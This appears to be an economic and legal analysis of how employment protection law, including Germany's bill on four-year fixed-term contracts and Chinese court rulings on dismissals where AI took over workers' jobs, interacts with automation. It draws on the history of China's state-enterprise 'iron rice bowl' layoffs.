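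Job security can also make training worthwhile. Suppose a course on a firm's own systems takes €6,000 worth of an employee's time and effort and leads to a raise of €3,000 a year for as long as the job lasts. The course pays for itself after two years, so an employee who expects to lose the job within 18 months has no reason to take it. The firm faces a similar calculation if it pays for the course. Dismissal protection lengthens the period in which both can benefit. This argument gets weaker if AI makes the skill obsolete within those two years, however long the job lasts.

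The argument may be stronger for innovation. The people who work in a claims department best understand how to automate it. If they will lose their jobs to automation, they have good reason to keep quiet about shortcuts or to describe their work as harder than it is. Protected employees can help without the same risk, and a firm that can't easily dismiss them has a reason to find them other useful work. Dismissal law could therefore speed up automation while keeping people employed. But protected employees can also more easily demand a share of the savings, which makes the investment less attractive to the firm.

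Severance also gives people time to look for work. Somebody with five years' service under the Jobs Act's scale left with five to ten months' pay, which is often enough to find a similar job elsewhere. It would help a translator or bookkeeper much less if AI had taken over similar jobs everywhere. Grandfathered rights like Italy's even give such people a reason to stay where they are, because they lose their old protection if they move to a new employer. They may then stay in a declining occupation when they would do better to leave it early.

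### Two-tier labour markets

Most European governments have avoided the kind of reform that Italy attempted in 2015. Boeri and Garibaldi observe that most reforms over the previous twenty years relaxed the rules only for fixed-term contracts. The result is a two-tier labour market in which permanent employees are well protected and temporary ones are not. The gap is particularly wide in southern Europe.

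A fixed-term contract lets a firm avoid dismissal costs because the job ends automatically. The employer needs no grounds, pays no severance for unfair dismissal and faces little risk of a lawsuit. A firm that lets such contracts expire and gives the work to AI has dismissed nobody. The lost jobs appear in statistics as reduced hiring, if at all.

This kind of reform is politically convenient because permanent employees, who are numerous and know what they would lose, keep their rights, while the people who get the weaker contracts mostly don't have the jobs yet. Even the Jobs Act spared existing staff, and Italy's Constitutional Court still struck down the part that took discretion away from judges in 2018. Employment protection therefore looks durable by the legal test, at least for those who already have it, but the share of workers it covers can shrink without any repeal.

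### Germany's bill on four-year contracts

Germany's government wants to make fixed-term contracts considerably easier to use. Under present law, a fixed-term contract without an objective reason, such as a temporary project, can last at most two years and be renewed at most three times within that period. The employee must not have worked for the same employer before. *Mögliche Ausweitung der Sachgrundlosen Befristung* (Lang, Dzienus and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions to the government from the Green parliamentary group, sets out these rules and the changes that the governing parties agreed on 1 July 2026.

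The cabinet approved a bill on 18 November. It would allow fixed-term contracts without an objective reason for people hired by 31 December 2030, lasting up to 48 months with up to six renewals, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Regierung erleichtert Befristungen von Jobs* (2026). The measure is officially temporary, but someone hired on the last day of 2030 could work under it until the end of 2034.

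The bill would also weaken protection for employees who earn more than about €180,000 a year. A court could end their employment in return for severance, without the special grounds it needs today. This change is modelled on an existing rule for risk-takers in banks, according to *Kündigungsschutzreform* (2026), an employer guide from the business site business-on.de. It would take effect twelve months after the rest of the law, so not before 2028. The package was still a bill on 25 November.

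Knauth (2026), in *Bundesregierung*, quotes the draft bill as saying that the changes should above all make it easier for firms to hire. This is plausible for jobs that AI may soon take over. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will become able to do a recruit's job between their second and fourth year, and that ending a permanent contract would cost six months' pay. Today the firm must decide after two years whether to let the person go or offer a permanent contract, with an expected dismissal cost of 3.6 months' pay. Under the bill, it could keep the person for two more years without taking on that expected cost.

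In that case, the recruit would get two more years of work, but might otherwise have got a permanent job. The Greens asked the government how many additional jobs it expected, on what basis, and how many permanent jobs it thought temporary ones would displace. These are the right questions, but the Italian studies cannot answer them because they examined changes to permanent staff's protection.

With six renewals, a firm could divide the 48 months into seven contracts of just under seven months each and check at the end of each one whether AI had become good enough to do the job.

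The longer limit may have a smaller effect than the figures suggest. *Bundesregierung tatenlos bei Einschränkung von Befristungen* (Ferschl, 2023), a summary of government figures by a Left Party member of parliament, reports that about 3.24 million employees in Germany (8.7%) had fixed-term contracts in 2022. Of these, 58%, or about 5% of all employees, had contracts with no objective reason. The summary adds that the great majority of fixed-term contracts run for only a short time, so the two-year limit does not affect most of them. Employers might use the contracts very differently once they expect to automate the work.

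Much also depends on whether a firm can rehire the same person. The July agreement envisaged a renewed "first hiring" by the same employer, but the law firm Littler noted that it left the future of the ban on previous employment unresolved. If that ban were lifted entirely, a firm could in principle follow one four-year series of contracts with another, and the limit would have little effect. But a 1999 EU directive obliges member states to prevent abusive chains of fixed-term contracts by requiring objective reasons, capping the total length or limiting the number of renewals, according to an expert's statement to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament.

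The bill would not change dismissal protection for ordinary permanent employees. But if a firm lost 8% of its permanent employees each year and hired only on fixed terms, permanent employees would make up 72% of a workforce of constant size after four years. The firm could then cut more than a quarter of its jobs within the next four years without dismissing anyone. The change for high earners would affect far fewer people, but it would apply where firms have the most to gain from automation. If AI can do a job for €20,000 a year, replacing an employee who earns €30,000 saves €10,000 a year, and replacing one who earns €180,000 saves €160,000.

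## Court rulings on dismissals caused by AI

Dismissal law protects an employee only if a court rejects the employer's reason for the dismissal. Chinese arbitrators and judges have considered several times whether a firm can dismiss somebody because AI has taken over the job, and the employee won in the best-known published cases. European courts mostly apply rules they developed for earlier machines and software, and some of those rules are much more favorable to employers.

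### China's test of a "major change"

China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss an employee without their agreement only on certain grounds, such as misconduct or incompetence, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026). Firms that replace one person with AI have tried to use Article 40(3). It applies when a "major change in objective circumstances" since the signing of the contract makes the contract impossible to carry out, and the two sides have failed to agree on new terms. The employer must then pay severance and either give 30 days' written notice or pay an extra month's wages.

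Beijing's high court and arbitration commission defined such a change in April 2024. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary (2026), it must be unforeseeable and either prevent the parties from fulfilling the main terms or make continuing disproportionately expensive or plainly unfair. Typical examples are natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production, according to *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025) in the newspaper 北京日报.

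Chinese courts have not let employers justify a dismissal by arguing that software now does the employee's work. They reason that the firm chose to buy the software, and they treat new technology as an ordinary business risk that an employer should expect and may not pass on to the employee.

The second part of this reasoning is weaker than the first, because few employers who hired people in 2009 could have foreseen what AI would do to those jobs. The courts avoid this difficulty by asking whether technological change in general is a normal risk of doing business, which it plainly is.

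The mention of disproportionate expense could matter more as the cost gap widens. But a firm would still have to show that the change came from outside. This would be easier for a firm losing orders to automated rivals than for one that automated early and profited from it, so the test may protect workers least in the firms where their jobs are most at risk.

### Liu, Zhou and Wei

The first of the three cases concerns a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand for a Beijing technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company began using AI to collect the data automatically and abolished his department. It dismissed him late that year under Article 40(3). An arbitration committee ruled the dismissal unlawful, and two courts agreed. They also found that the company had not shown it had tried to renegotiate his contract. Beijing's labour bureau published the case on 26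 December 2025 as one of its ten typical arbitration cases of the year.

Zhou joined a company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. He checked AI models' answers and filtered out illegal or private content until models took over that work. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. He learned only during arbitration that the company considered his work redundant because of AI, Sixth Tone reported in *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*.

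The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld a ruling in the worker's favor in April 2026. It found that the company was not shrinking or in difficulty and had not shown that the contract was impossible to carry out. It also found that offering him a 40% pay cut was not reasonable. In a separate statement on the case, the court said that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress, as Swezey (2026) reported in *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*.

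Wei, a graphic designer in Guangzhou, had worked for a technology company for over three years when AI took over his work. The company paid him 41,000 yuan in severance. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was illegal and ordered the company to pay another 35,000 yuan, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*. The court published the case in June 2026. This may be the same case of a Guangzhou designer that China Daily dates to 2024.

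The judges in these cases urged employers to offer training or another post before dismissing anyone. It is less clear whether a firm that makes a fair offer can lawfully dismiss an employee who refuses it. If adopting AI is never an objective change, the quality of the offer should not matter under Article 40(3). Yet Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, expects courts to examine whether circumstances really changed, whether the firm negotiated fairly, and whether it offered training and reassignment.

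### The price of an unlawful dismissal

None of these rulings reinstated an employee. Chinese law allows employees to ask for their jobs back, but if they don't ask or the contract can no longer continue, the employer pays compensation instead. Liu and Zhou both sought money. Even if an employee asks for the job back, a court could easily conclude that a job in an abolished department cannot continue.

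The compensation is twice the statutory severance, which is normally one month's pay for each year of service. Liu would therefore receive 31 months' pay for his fifteen and a half years. The Leodex news article *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation* gives his award as 791,815 yuan. Official accounts do not confirm this sum, but it would fit the formula if he earned about 25,500 yuan a month.

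Zhou's award is harder to interpret. The court ordered the company to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, a little over ten months' pay. Twice the statutory severance for his length of service would have been at most six months' pay, so the award must include other losses. It is also unclear whether the award replaced the company's earlier offer or was added to it. If it replaced the offer, he received about 50,000 yuan less than he had turned down.

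Either way, the company could afford the award. If AI did Zhou's job for 30% of his salary, the company would save 17,500 yuan a month and recover the 260,000 yuan in 15 months. Keeping him in the lower post at his old salary might have cost more. If his work there was worth 15,000 yuan a month, the company would have lost 10,000 yuan a month, and its losses would have exceeded the award after 26 months.

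The rulings therefore make employers pay for dismissing workers over AI but do not guarantee employment. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes the courts as holding employers responsible for keeping such workers on the payroll. This accurately describes the judges' reasoning, but the employers only had to pay compensation.

For most employers, the expected cost of an unlawful dismissal is lower still, because a dismissed employee has to bring a case. Employers owe ordinary severance even when an employee agrees to leave, so breaking the law adds one more month's pay for each year of service. If one in four dismissed employees sued and won, the firm's expected severance bill would rise by only a quarter. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the Chinese state lacks the capacity and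 the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. But more people may be going to court. Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, almost 62% more than the year before, and a growing number involved AI and big data.

### A lawful way to dismiss many people at once

Article 41 of the same law allows collective redundancies on grounds that include "major technological innovation". The firm must be cutting at least 20 people or a tenth of its staff. It must first try to change their contracts, consult the union or the whole workforce, and report its plan to the labour authorities. If it does all this, it owes ordinary severance, not double.

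This gives firms an incentive to replace many workers at once. A firm may have to pay twice the statutory severance if it replaces one designer with AI, but only the statutory amount per worker if it replaces 50 and follows the Article 41 procedure. Liu lost his job along with his whole department, but his employer relied on Article 40(3), so the courts did not have to decide whether Article 41 would have allowed the cuts. The Star's report that judges have ruled out AI as a justification for mass layoffs therefore overstates the rulings.

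### How much the Chinese rulings bind anyone

A Chinese court does not have to follow another court's earlier decision, but authorities publish "typical cases" to show judges and employers how they want similar disputes decided. Hangzhou's court published Zhou's case in a set of these just before International Workers' Day. Jiang considers the designation significant because other courts can now follow the ruling, and she has found that people are far more willing to sue. But authorities choose which cases to publish, so three victories are weak evidence of how often employees win.

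A firmer rule would have to come from the Supreme People's Court or from legislation. The court issues interpretations that lower courts must apply, and in August 2025 it released one on labour disputes, along with its own typical cases (Supreme People's Court Monitor, *2025 Labor Dispute Interpretation II*, 2025). In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it was working on comprehensive AI legislation (Zhang, *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*, 2026).

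The full text of the State Council's October 2026 guidelines, published by 凤凰网 in *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), contains no new restriction on dismissal. The guidelines encourage firms to "explore" a buffer period for warning affected employees early and helping them move to other work. The newspaper 新京报 pointed out in *国务院部署应对AI替岗* (2026) that they set neither a length nor a wage for this period. It also noted that introducing AI is not in itself a legal ground for dismissal, which matches the courts' view.

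The newspaper describes a subtitle translator in Guangdong, surnamed Guo, whose employer gave all her work to AI. She negotiated one month to look for another job while still working. The new guidelines would encourage, but not require, her employer to offer something similar.

The risk assessments in the guidelines could go further than the courts have, because an assessment can stop a firm from automating, whereas a court can only decide who pays afterwards. Officials are to carry out the assessments when reviewing certain AI projects that need market-access approval and could displace many people. Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, already assesses major projects of all kinds in this way. By the end of November 2025 it had examined 13 and put one on hold, a platform for managing electricity supply, partly because the platform would support too few jobs. The national guidelines do not yet specify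 which industries they cover or how large an expected job loss must be to require an assessment.

### Germany and France

German courts start from nearly the opposite position to China's. Under the Protection Against Dismissal Act, an employer may dismiss people for urgent operational reasons, and a decision to automate can provide one. Judges intervene only if the decision was obviously irrational or arbitrary, and don't review whether it was wise or necessary.

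Courts do examine the consequences of the employer's decision. The employer must show that the work will no longer exist by the end of the notice period and that no vacant post would suit the employee, even after reasonable retraining. It must also make a "social selection", comparing employees in similar jobs by length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. The firm may therefore have to keep the person whose tasks AI took over and dismiss a younger colleague with no children.

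The Federal Labour Court tightened the first requirement in 1999. If the employer's business decision is little more than cutting a post, the employer has to explain in detail how the remaining staff will manage the work. This could matter a lot for AI that needs checking. Suppose software takes over 30 of a clerk's 40 weekly hours but creates eight hours of checking for colleagues. The employer would have to explain how the remaining staff will do the clerk's other ten hours of work as well as the eight hours of checking. As the software improves, both numbers fall and the dismissal becomes easier to defend.

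French law is even more explicit, because its Labour Code lists technological change as an economic ground for dismissal, separate from financial difficulties and from reorganisation to protect competitiveness. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such disputes, has accepted that new technology can justify dismissal even if the firm's competitiveness is not in danger. The employer must show that the technology removed or transformed the job, that it tried to help the employee adapt, and that it looked for another post within the company or its group in France. A Chinese court would probably reject technological change as a ground for dismissal.

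### A bot in Las Palmas and a designer in Rome

Spanish law allows dismissals for technical causes, which the Workers' Statute defines as changes in the means or instruments of production. Software that takes over office work seems to fit this definition. Yet in September 2019 a labour court in Las Palmas de Gran Canaria ruled for an administrative employee who was dismissed after her company gave her debt-collection work to a bot. The judge reasoned that automating merely to cut costs and become more competitive does not justify a dismissal, because this would put the freedom to run a business ahead of the right to work. By this standard, an employer would have to prove some need beyond the savings.

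This reasoning is close to that of the Chinese courts, but it comes from a single first-instance decision that binds no other court. It is also hard to reconcile with the statute, since firms rarely change their instruments of production for reasons other than cost or competitiveness.

Italian law allows dismissal for objective reasons connected with production and the organisation of work. Since a 2016 ruling by Italy's highest court, employers have not had to prove a crisis, and wanting greater efficiency or profit can be enough. They must still show that the reorganisation is real, that it caused the loss of the worker's job, and that they had no other suitable post for the worker.

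In November 2025 the Tribunal of Rome applied these rules and upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer at a cybersecurity company. The company was in financial difficulty and had decided to concentrate on its main business. It used AI tools for some of the remaining design work.

Wei had the same occupation as the employee in Rome, but won. The outcomes differ partly because of the law, since the Italian court accepted a reorganisation that the company had chosen to make. But the Roman company was also in financial trouble, whereas the Hangzhou court had stressed that Zhou's employer was not. A Chinese employer with falling revenue might therefore do better than Wei's did, and the Roman ruling does not establish how an Italian court would treat a highly profitable firm that dismissed people only because AI was cheaper.

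### What the employer pays if it loses

The remedies differ as much as the grounds do. The table shows how many months' pay an employer owes an employee under 50 with ten years' service at a medium-sized firm, excluding notice and back pay. China caps the amount for high earners.

| Country | Lawful dismissal | Unlawful dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 20, or the job back |
| Germany | No general entitlement | The job continues; up to 12 if a court ends the contract |
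| France | 2.5 | 5.5 to 12.5 |
| Spain | 6.6 | 10.8, or the job back if the employer prefers |
| Italy | No general entitlement | 6 to 36, or the job back in some cases |

In Spain, losing in court adds only about four months' pay to what the firm would have owed anyway. If AI saves 70% of the wage, the firm recovers this in six months. Even if every Spanish court adopted the reasoning from Las Palmas, the extra pay would hardly deter a firm confident in its software. In China, the firm would need 14 months to recover the extra ten months' pay.

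Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing in Munich, told Michigan Public that Chinese law is to some extent more protective than German law. This holds for the grounds of dismissal, but a German employee who wins is in a stronger position, because an unlawful dismissal is void and the employment simply continues. In practice most German cases end in a settlement, and the employee can demand more because the firm might otherwise have to take them back. (The bill on high earners would remove much of this bargaining power for the people it covers.)

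Italy has partly returned to reinstatement. In 2024 its Constitutional Court ruled that employees hired under the Jobs Act must get their jobs back if the economic reason for their dismissal did not exist. If the employer merely failed to look for another post for the employee, it still owes only compensation. An employer that falsely claims to have automated a job therefore risks having to take the employee back, while one that really has automated it may only have to pay compensation.

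A German or Italian firm that loses because it prepared its case badly can also run the software for longer, document the hours it saves, check for vacancies and give notice again. The first ruling may have kept the employee in work for another year, but by then the AI will probably be better at the job.

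## Firm data and records on Chinese state-enterprise staffing

The Chinese government once ordered the enterprises it owned to keep very large numbers of people in work. In 1996 these enterprises still employed 57.4% of the country's urban workers, but within about a decade state manufacturers had cut well over half of their jobs. Researchers have unusually good data on the job cuts because a national survey covered every state-owned industrial firm from 1998.

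### Jobs for life

Under the planned economy, a job in a state enterprise came with a stable wage and near-total security, known as the iron rice bowl. Stanway (2016), in *Heralding Social, Financial Change, China aims blow at "Iron Rice Bowl"*, dates the system to 1951. Many of the firms had started as government bureaus, and they often ran a region's entire social infrastructure. Workers depended on their employer for housing, health care and a pension, so losing the job would have meant losing most of their welfare benefits too.

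Chinese state workers rarely quit or lost their jobs. *Recasting the Iron Rice Bowl* (Berkowitz, Ma and Nishioka, 2015 draft) cites the economist Barry Naughton's finding that firms could not dismiss workers, in law or in practice, and that retiring employees could often pass their jobs on to their children. Managers gained some power over hiring and firing after market reforms began in 1978, but in 1989 only 0.5% of state workers resigned, were dismissed or did not have their contracts renewed. At that rate, and with no retirements, a firm would have taken 138 years to lose half its workers.

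The iron rice bowl gave workers very strict employment protection and also required firms to take the people officials assigned to them, whether or not they were needed. Firms therefore could not reduce their headcount by laying people off or by hiring fewer. Few mandates in market economies have come close to restricting both layoffs and hiring decisions this way.

### Why the state covered the losses

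Managers could afford this because of what the Hungarian economist János Kornai named the "soft budget constraint." Closure rates show how soft it was. From 1991 to 1995, less than 1% of China's state-owned industrial firms closed each year, compared with 13% of private ones, according to Hsieh and Song's *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (2015).

Lin, Cai and Li (1998), in *Competition, Policy Burdens, and State-Owned Enterprise Reform*, argue that the social duties of state firms both caused losses and excused them. Suppose a factory has 1,000 more workers than it needs and pays each of them 6,000 yuan a year. The duty to keep them costs it 6 million yuan. If the factory loses 10 million, the other 4 million must come from something else, such as bad management. But officials see only the total:

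*reported loss = cost of the duty + cost of mismanagement*

The state imposed the duty, so it can hardly refuse to pay for it. The manager has every reason to blame the whole 10 million on surplus workers, and officials cannot prove otherwise, so they cover all of it. The manager learns that waste costs the firm nothing. Hu, Lin and Yan (2021) use the same argument in *Incentives, Policy Burdens and Supervision Intensity* to explain why successive reforms of state firms worked well in selected pilots but less well once the government extended them to most firms.

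According to Guriev's *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, bureaucrats who supervise a failing firm prefer to keep funding it and hope for a recovery, because selling it would mean admitting that they had failed.

If Lin, Cai and Li are right, the problem comes more from the duty to keep workers than from state ownership. Li (2008), in *Employment burden, government ownership and soft budget constraints*, argues that privatising a firm would not harden its budget as long as it still had to maintain employment. A private insurer that had to keep its claims handlers after automating their work could likewise ask for public money whenever it made a loss, and blame the mandate for losses that had other causes.

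A government could try to avoid this by paying a fixed sum for each surplus worker and nothing else. Somebody would then have to decide who is surplus, which is already hard in a steelworks with too many furnace hands. Once AI can do part of almost every job, a firm could plausibly call most of its staff surplus and claim the payment for them, including people it would have employed anyway.

### How many workers were surplus

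A worker is surplus, in the economic sense, if letting them go would save the firm more in pay than it would lose in output. Dong and Putterman (2001), in *On the Emergence of Labour Redundancy in China's State Industry*, estimated surplus labour in 752 state industrial firms from 1980 to 1994. They compared the output an additional worker added with the full cost of employing one, including bonuses, subsidies and benefits in kind.

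Their results indicate that overstaffing was not widespread before the reforms, contrary to the usual picture of a planned economy full of idle workers. It grew during the 1980s and had become severe by the 1990s, with large differences between industries. The guarantee of a job for life predated the problem, so the same guarantee became more expensive as conditions around the firms changed. A mandate to keep people whose work AI can do would follow a similar course, though probably faster.

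Estimates of the surplus in the 1990s vary with the definition:

| Definition of surplus | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Idle staff with no definite position, 1995 survey | More than 10% of staff in about half of state firms |
| Surplus labour in state industry, late 1990s | 20–25% of employment |
| All staff needed to explain low output per worker, 1998 | 54% of employment |

Hsieh and Song cite the first figure from a survey by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The second appears in *Labour market aspects of state enterprise reform in China*, by Fan, Lunati and O'Connor. The third is Hsieh and Song's own upper bound. They assume that surplus staff were the only reason any state firm produced less per worker than private firms in its industry. They call this assumption extreme, since old machinery and poor management also reduce output.

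Even the middle estimate implies a heavy burden. If wages were 40% of a firm's value added and a quarter of its workers were surplus, those workers cost it 10% of value added. State manufacturers' total profits in 1998 were only 2.8% of value added.

### What ended the guarantee

By the early 1990s state firms were draining the budgets of local governments, which owned many of them. Lovely and Liang (2018), in *State Enterprise Reform in China*, report that these firms' losses brought some local governments close to insolvency. State banks had kept lending to such firms to cover their unpaid costs, but the firms had little prospect of repaying the loans. Bai, Lu and Tao, in *The Multitask Theory of State Enterprise Reform*, observe that most state firms were unprofitable, and that the few profitable ones tended to be in industries where the government protected them.

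The change was greater competition. A firm with no rivals can pass the wages of surplus staff on to its customers through higher prices. After 1978, and especially in the 1990s, customers could increasingly buy from private and foreign firms that had never offered lifetime employment. China had 440,000 private enterprises in 1996 and 1.32 million in 2001, according to China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group.

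Hsieh and Song give the state's share of value added in industries that the government considered strategic. Even there, it held its position only in some:

| Industry | State share, 1998 | State share, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 100% | 97% |
| Electricity and heat | 86% | 88% |
| Coal mining | 82% | 66% |
| Iron and steel | 79% | 46% |
| Chemicals | 51% | 24% |
| Communication equipment | 42% | 8% |

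A state firm that adopts AI and dismisses nobody pays the same wages as before, plus the cost of the AI. Its profits need not fall by much unless a rival with fewer staff cuts its prices. Unlike a telephone maker, an electricity grid could therefore keep employing people for a very long time after AI had taken over their work, as long as the state kept competitors out and customers put up with the price.

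Nearly two decades passed between the first market reforms and the mass layoffs, partly because private firms had to build factories and find workers before they could take the state firms' customers. A firm that runs mostly on software needs fewer factories and workers.

### The layoffs

The government began closing and restructuring loss-making state firms in earnest in the mid-1990s. The Communist Party's slogan was to grasp the large firms and let go of the small. China Labour Bulletin counts 64,737 state firms in 1998 and 27,477 in 2005. By the end of 2001 the authorities had restructured 86% of state firms and partly or fully privatised about 70%.

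Almost 50 million people, 40% of the public-enterprise workforce, lost their jobs over roughly a decade, according to Naughton's figures in Lovely and Liang. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada puts job losses at state firms at more than 30 million between 1998 and 2005. The two figures are compatible because the first covers a longer period and probably more kinds of public enterprise.

In Hsieh and Song's data, state industrial firms employed about 31 million people in 1998. Almost half worked for firms that had closed by 2007, and another tenth for firms that the state had privatised. Some of the closures were probably reorganisations. For example, the steelmaker Baoshan technically closed in 2000, but a new listed company under state control took over its assets. Firms that stayed open in state hands cut 3.6 million jobs. Hsieh and Song describe this as about 40% of those firms' initial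 employment, although the totals in their employment table imply 27%. On either figure, far more people had worked for the firms that closed than lost jobs at the firms that stayed open. A rule against dismissals would not have protected workers at the closed firms once the state stopped covering the losses.

Most of these people became *xiagang*, or "off-post", an official status for permanent state workers whose firm no longer had work for them but who kept a formal tie to it. From 1998, firms ran re-employment centres that paid these workers' living allowances and social insurance contributions for up to three years, and offered training and help finding work. In principle the firm, the government and social insurance funds each paid a third of the cost, but a firm that was closing because it had no money could rarely pay its share.

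The centres resembled Germany's *Transfer-Kurzarbeitergeld*, which also moves people into a separate unit while they look for work, but supported them for three times as long. They replaced a guaranteed job with some guaranteed income for a fixed period. China then phased them out in favour of ordinary unemployment insurance.

Laid-off state workers were often worse off afterwards. *Employment in China*, an International Labour Organization paper, records that formal urban employment fell, unemployment became a major problem, and irregular work grew rapidly among both laid-off workers and rural migrants. Many people protested in the streets over unpaid wages and pensions.

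Private industrial firms founded between 1999 and 2007 employed 30.8 million people by 2007, almost as many as the entire state industrial sector had employed in 1998. These jobs did not necessarily go to former state workers, and a 50-year-old machinist in the north-east was unlikely to benefit from a vacancy in a southern electronics factory, but the economy as a whole had new jobs for workers to move into. If AI left fewer such jobs, a government would find it much harder to give up its employment guarantee, even if it could no longer pay for it.

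### How firms changed without the duty

Between 1998 and 2007, output per worker at surviving state firms rose from about 60% of the private-firm level to 75%. Hsieh and Song attribute much of this to the loss of surplus staff. Output per unit of capital rose less, from about 35% of the private-firm level to 47%, which suggests that state firms still had easier access to money than private firms did.

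Privatised firms improved about as much as those the state kept. This supports Lin, Cai and Li, because it implies that dropping the duty to employ people mattered more than changing the owner. State firms founded after 1998 are further evidence, since they had never taken on surplus workers and produced about as much per worker as private firms did.

In the published version of *Recasting the Iron Rice Bowl*, Berkowitz, Ma and Nishioka (2017) find that state firms became more profitable largely because they faced less political pressure to hire and their capital became cheaper, while restructuring remained limited. In the 2015 draft, state manufacturers' profits rose from 2.8% to 21.6% of value added between 1998 and 2007, employment fell by 62.5%, and capital per worker rose by 151%. Most state firms were still less productive than private and foreign ones. Only the largest firms with close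 ties to the central government had similar productivity. Privatised firms' lead over those the state kept also grew, from 4.8% to 6.4%.

The disagreement is partly about measurement, since Hsieh and Song count only labour and capital as inputs, while Berkowitz and colleagues also count materials. Both teams agree that state firms shed labour on a large scale and that this made the firms look much better.

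The most useful number in the draft is an estimate of the political pressure itself. In the model, managers of state firms care about profits but also gain politically from employing people, so they behave as if workers cost less than they really do. Write *φ* for the strength of this pressure, which equals 1 for a firm that cares only about profit. The firm keeps hiring until

*value of the last worker's output = w/φ*

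Berkowitz and colleagues infer *φ* by comparing the share of income that state firms spent on labour with the share other firms spent. Their estimates imply that *φ* fell from 2.21 in 1998 to 1.37 in 2007. Managers in 1998 thus acted as if they could ignore 55% of the wage, and kept workers who produced as little as 45% of their pay. By 2007 that minimum had risen to 73%.

If AI can do a job for *c*, the worker's output is worth no more than *c* to the firm. Managers under the political pressure of 1998 would therefore keep a worker until AI cost less than 45% of the wage, and managers under the pressure of 2007 would do so until it cost less than 73%. These thresholds are rough, because they assume that politics explains all of the extra spending on labour and they come from manufacturing two decades ago. They suggest that even in 1998, when surplus labour was ruining local governments,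 the pressure on an average state firm was too weak to protect a job that AI could do for a third of the wage.

Berkowitz and colleagues also found that firms could readily replace workers with machines in most of the 136 manufacturing industries they examined. As capital became cheaper for state firms, they bought more of it and employed fewer people. The remaining employees' real wages more than tripled, and by 2007 they earned almost 50% more than workers in private firms. Batson (2017), in *Layoffs and the limits of state-enterprise reform*, suggests that public resentment of state employees' pay grew partly because the jobs had become scarce.

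The economy gained little directly from closing and selling state firms. Hsieh and Song attribute about 3% of industrial growth between 1998 and 2007 to it, and 21% to changes at the firms the state kept and the new ones it founded. If these figures are right, the firms that closed had held back output much less than their losses suggested, although their workers bore most of the harm from reform. The calculation depends on a model and leaves out any effect that the threat of closure had on the surviving firms.

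### Collapse or retreat

One could read this history as the collapse of an employment mandate. In *Labor Restructuring in China*, Dong and Xu (2012) analysed firm data for 1998 to 2002 and found deep public-sector job cuts once the state withdrew its guarantees. By the payment test, the "iron rice bowl" system of guaranteed jobs failed when the state could no longer afford it.

Another reading is that the state retreated to the firms it cared about most and kept the system there. Lovely and Liang count a firm as state-controlled if it is registered as state-owned or if the state holds a controlling stake. In 2006, such firms made up about 5% of industrial enterprises above a minimum size but produced 31% of industrial output. The state had tended to keep firms that were larger, better able to cover their debts and less profitable. Gu argues in a working paper that the reforms strengthened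 the state economy by leaving it with monopolies in critical industries, and that Xi Jinping's government has continued on that path since 2012.

Gu's reading is right about ownership but not about jobs, because state firms seem to have survived with a much weaker duty to employ people. Some of the old duty remained. Brooks and Tao (2003), in *China's Labor Market Performance and Challenges*, still found a sizable labour surplus in state firms after the largest layoffs, and in 2016 Beijing was still ordering state firms to stop providing cradle-to-grave welfare. But Batson notes that employment in state firms rose only modestly after 2010, although privatisation had largely stopped. If the duty had survived intact, a growing state sector should have hired many more people.

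Cooper, Gong and Yan (2015) find in *Dynamic labor demand in China* that public manufacturing plants maximise long-run profits and do not behave as if they had a soft budget constraint. Public plants do face a higher cost of changing their workforce quickly, possibly because they take the social costs of layoffs into account. This cost rises with the square of the change. Cutting 100 workers in a single year costs 100 × 100 = 10,000 units, while cutting ten a year for ten years costs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. A plant with these costs ends up with the same number of workers as a private one, but takes longer to get there.

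For workers this is a real benefit, much like the one in the models of gradual automation, but it does not preserve the jobs.

### Graduates, targets and AI

Since 2020, the government has repeatedly asked state firms to maintain or expand their recruitment of graduates. In 2023, the State Council's General Office offered them an incentive. The state normally ties a firm's total wage bill to its performance, but firms that hired more graduates than the wage bill allowed could get permission for a one-off increase, which then counted toward the following year's limit. The appeal to state firms in June 2026 continued this policy. Michigan Public reported that nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find a job that month.

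This is almost the reverse of the iron rice bowl, which mainly protected people who already had jobs. It also differs from the court rulings that have made private employers pay for dismissing people over AI, because it affects hiring.

State firms can hire only a small share of each year's graduates. State industrial firms employed about 17 million people in 2007, according to Hsieh and Song. If a sector of that size replaced 5% of its staff every year and filled every vacancy with a new graduate, it would hire 840,000 of them, less than 7% of the 12.7 million in the class of 2026. State banks, telecoms operators and builders would hire more, but hardly enough to change this conclusion.

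A firm can also meet a hiring target while cutting its total staff. Suppose a state bank has 400,000 staff and 20,000 leave each year. If it hires 15,000 graduates a year, it can truthfully report a large recruitment drive while shrinking by 5,000 people a year and giving their work to AI. After ten years it would have 350,000 staff, without having dismissed anyone or missed its target. To protect headcount, the state would have to set a target for total employment. It would also have to set one for the work those people do, because the bank could otherwise fill the numbers with low-paid posts.

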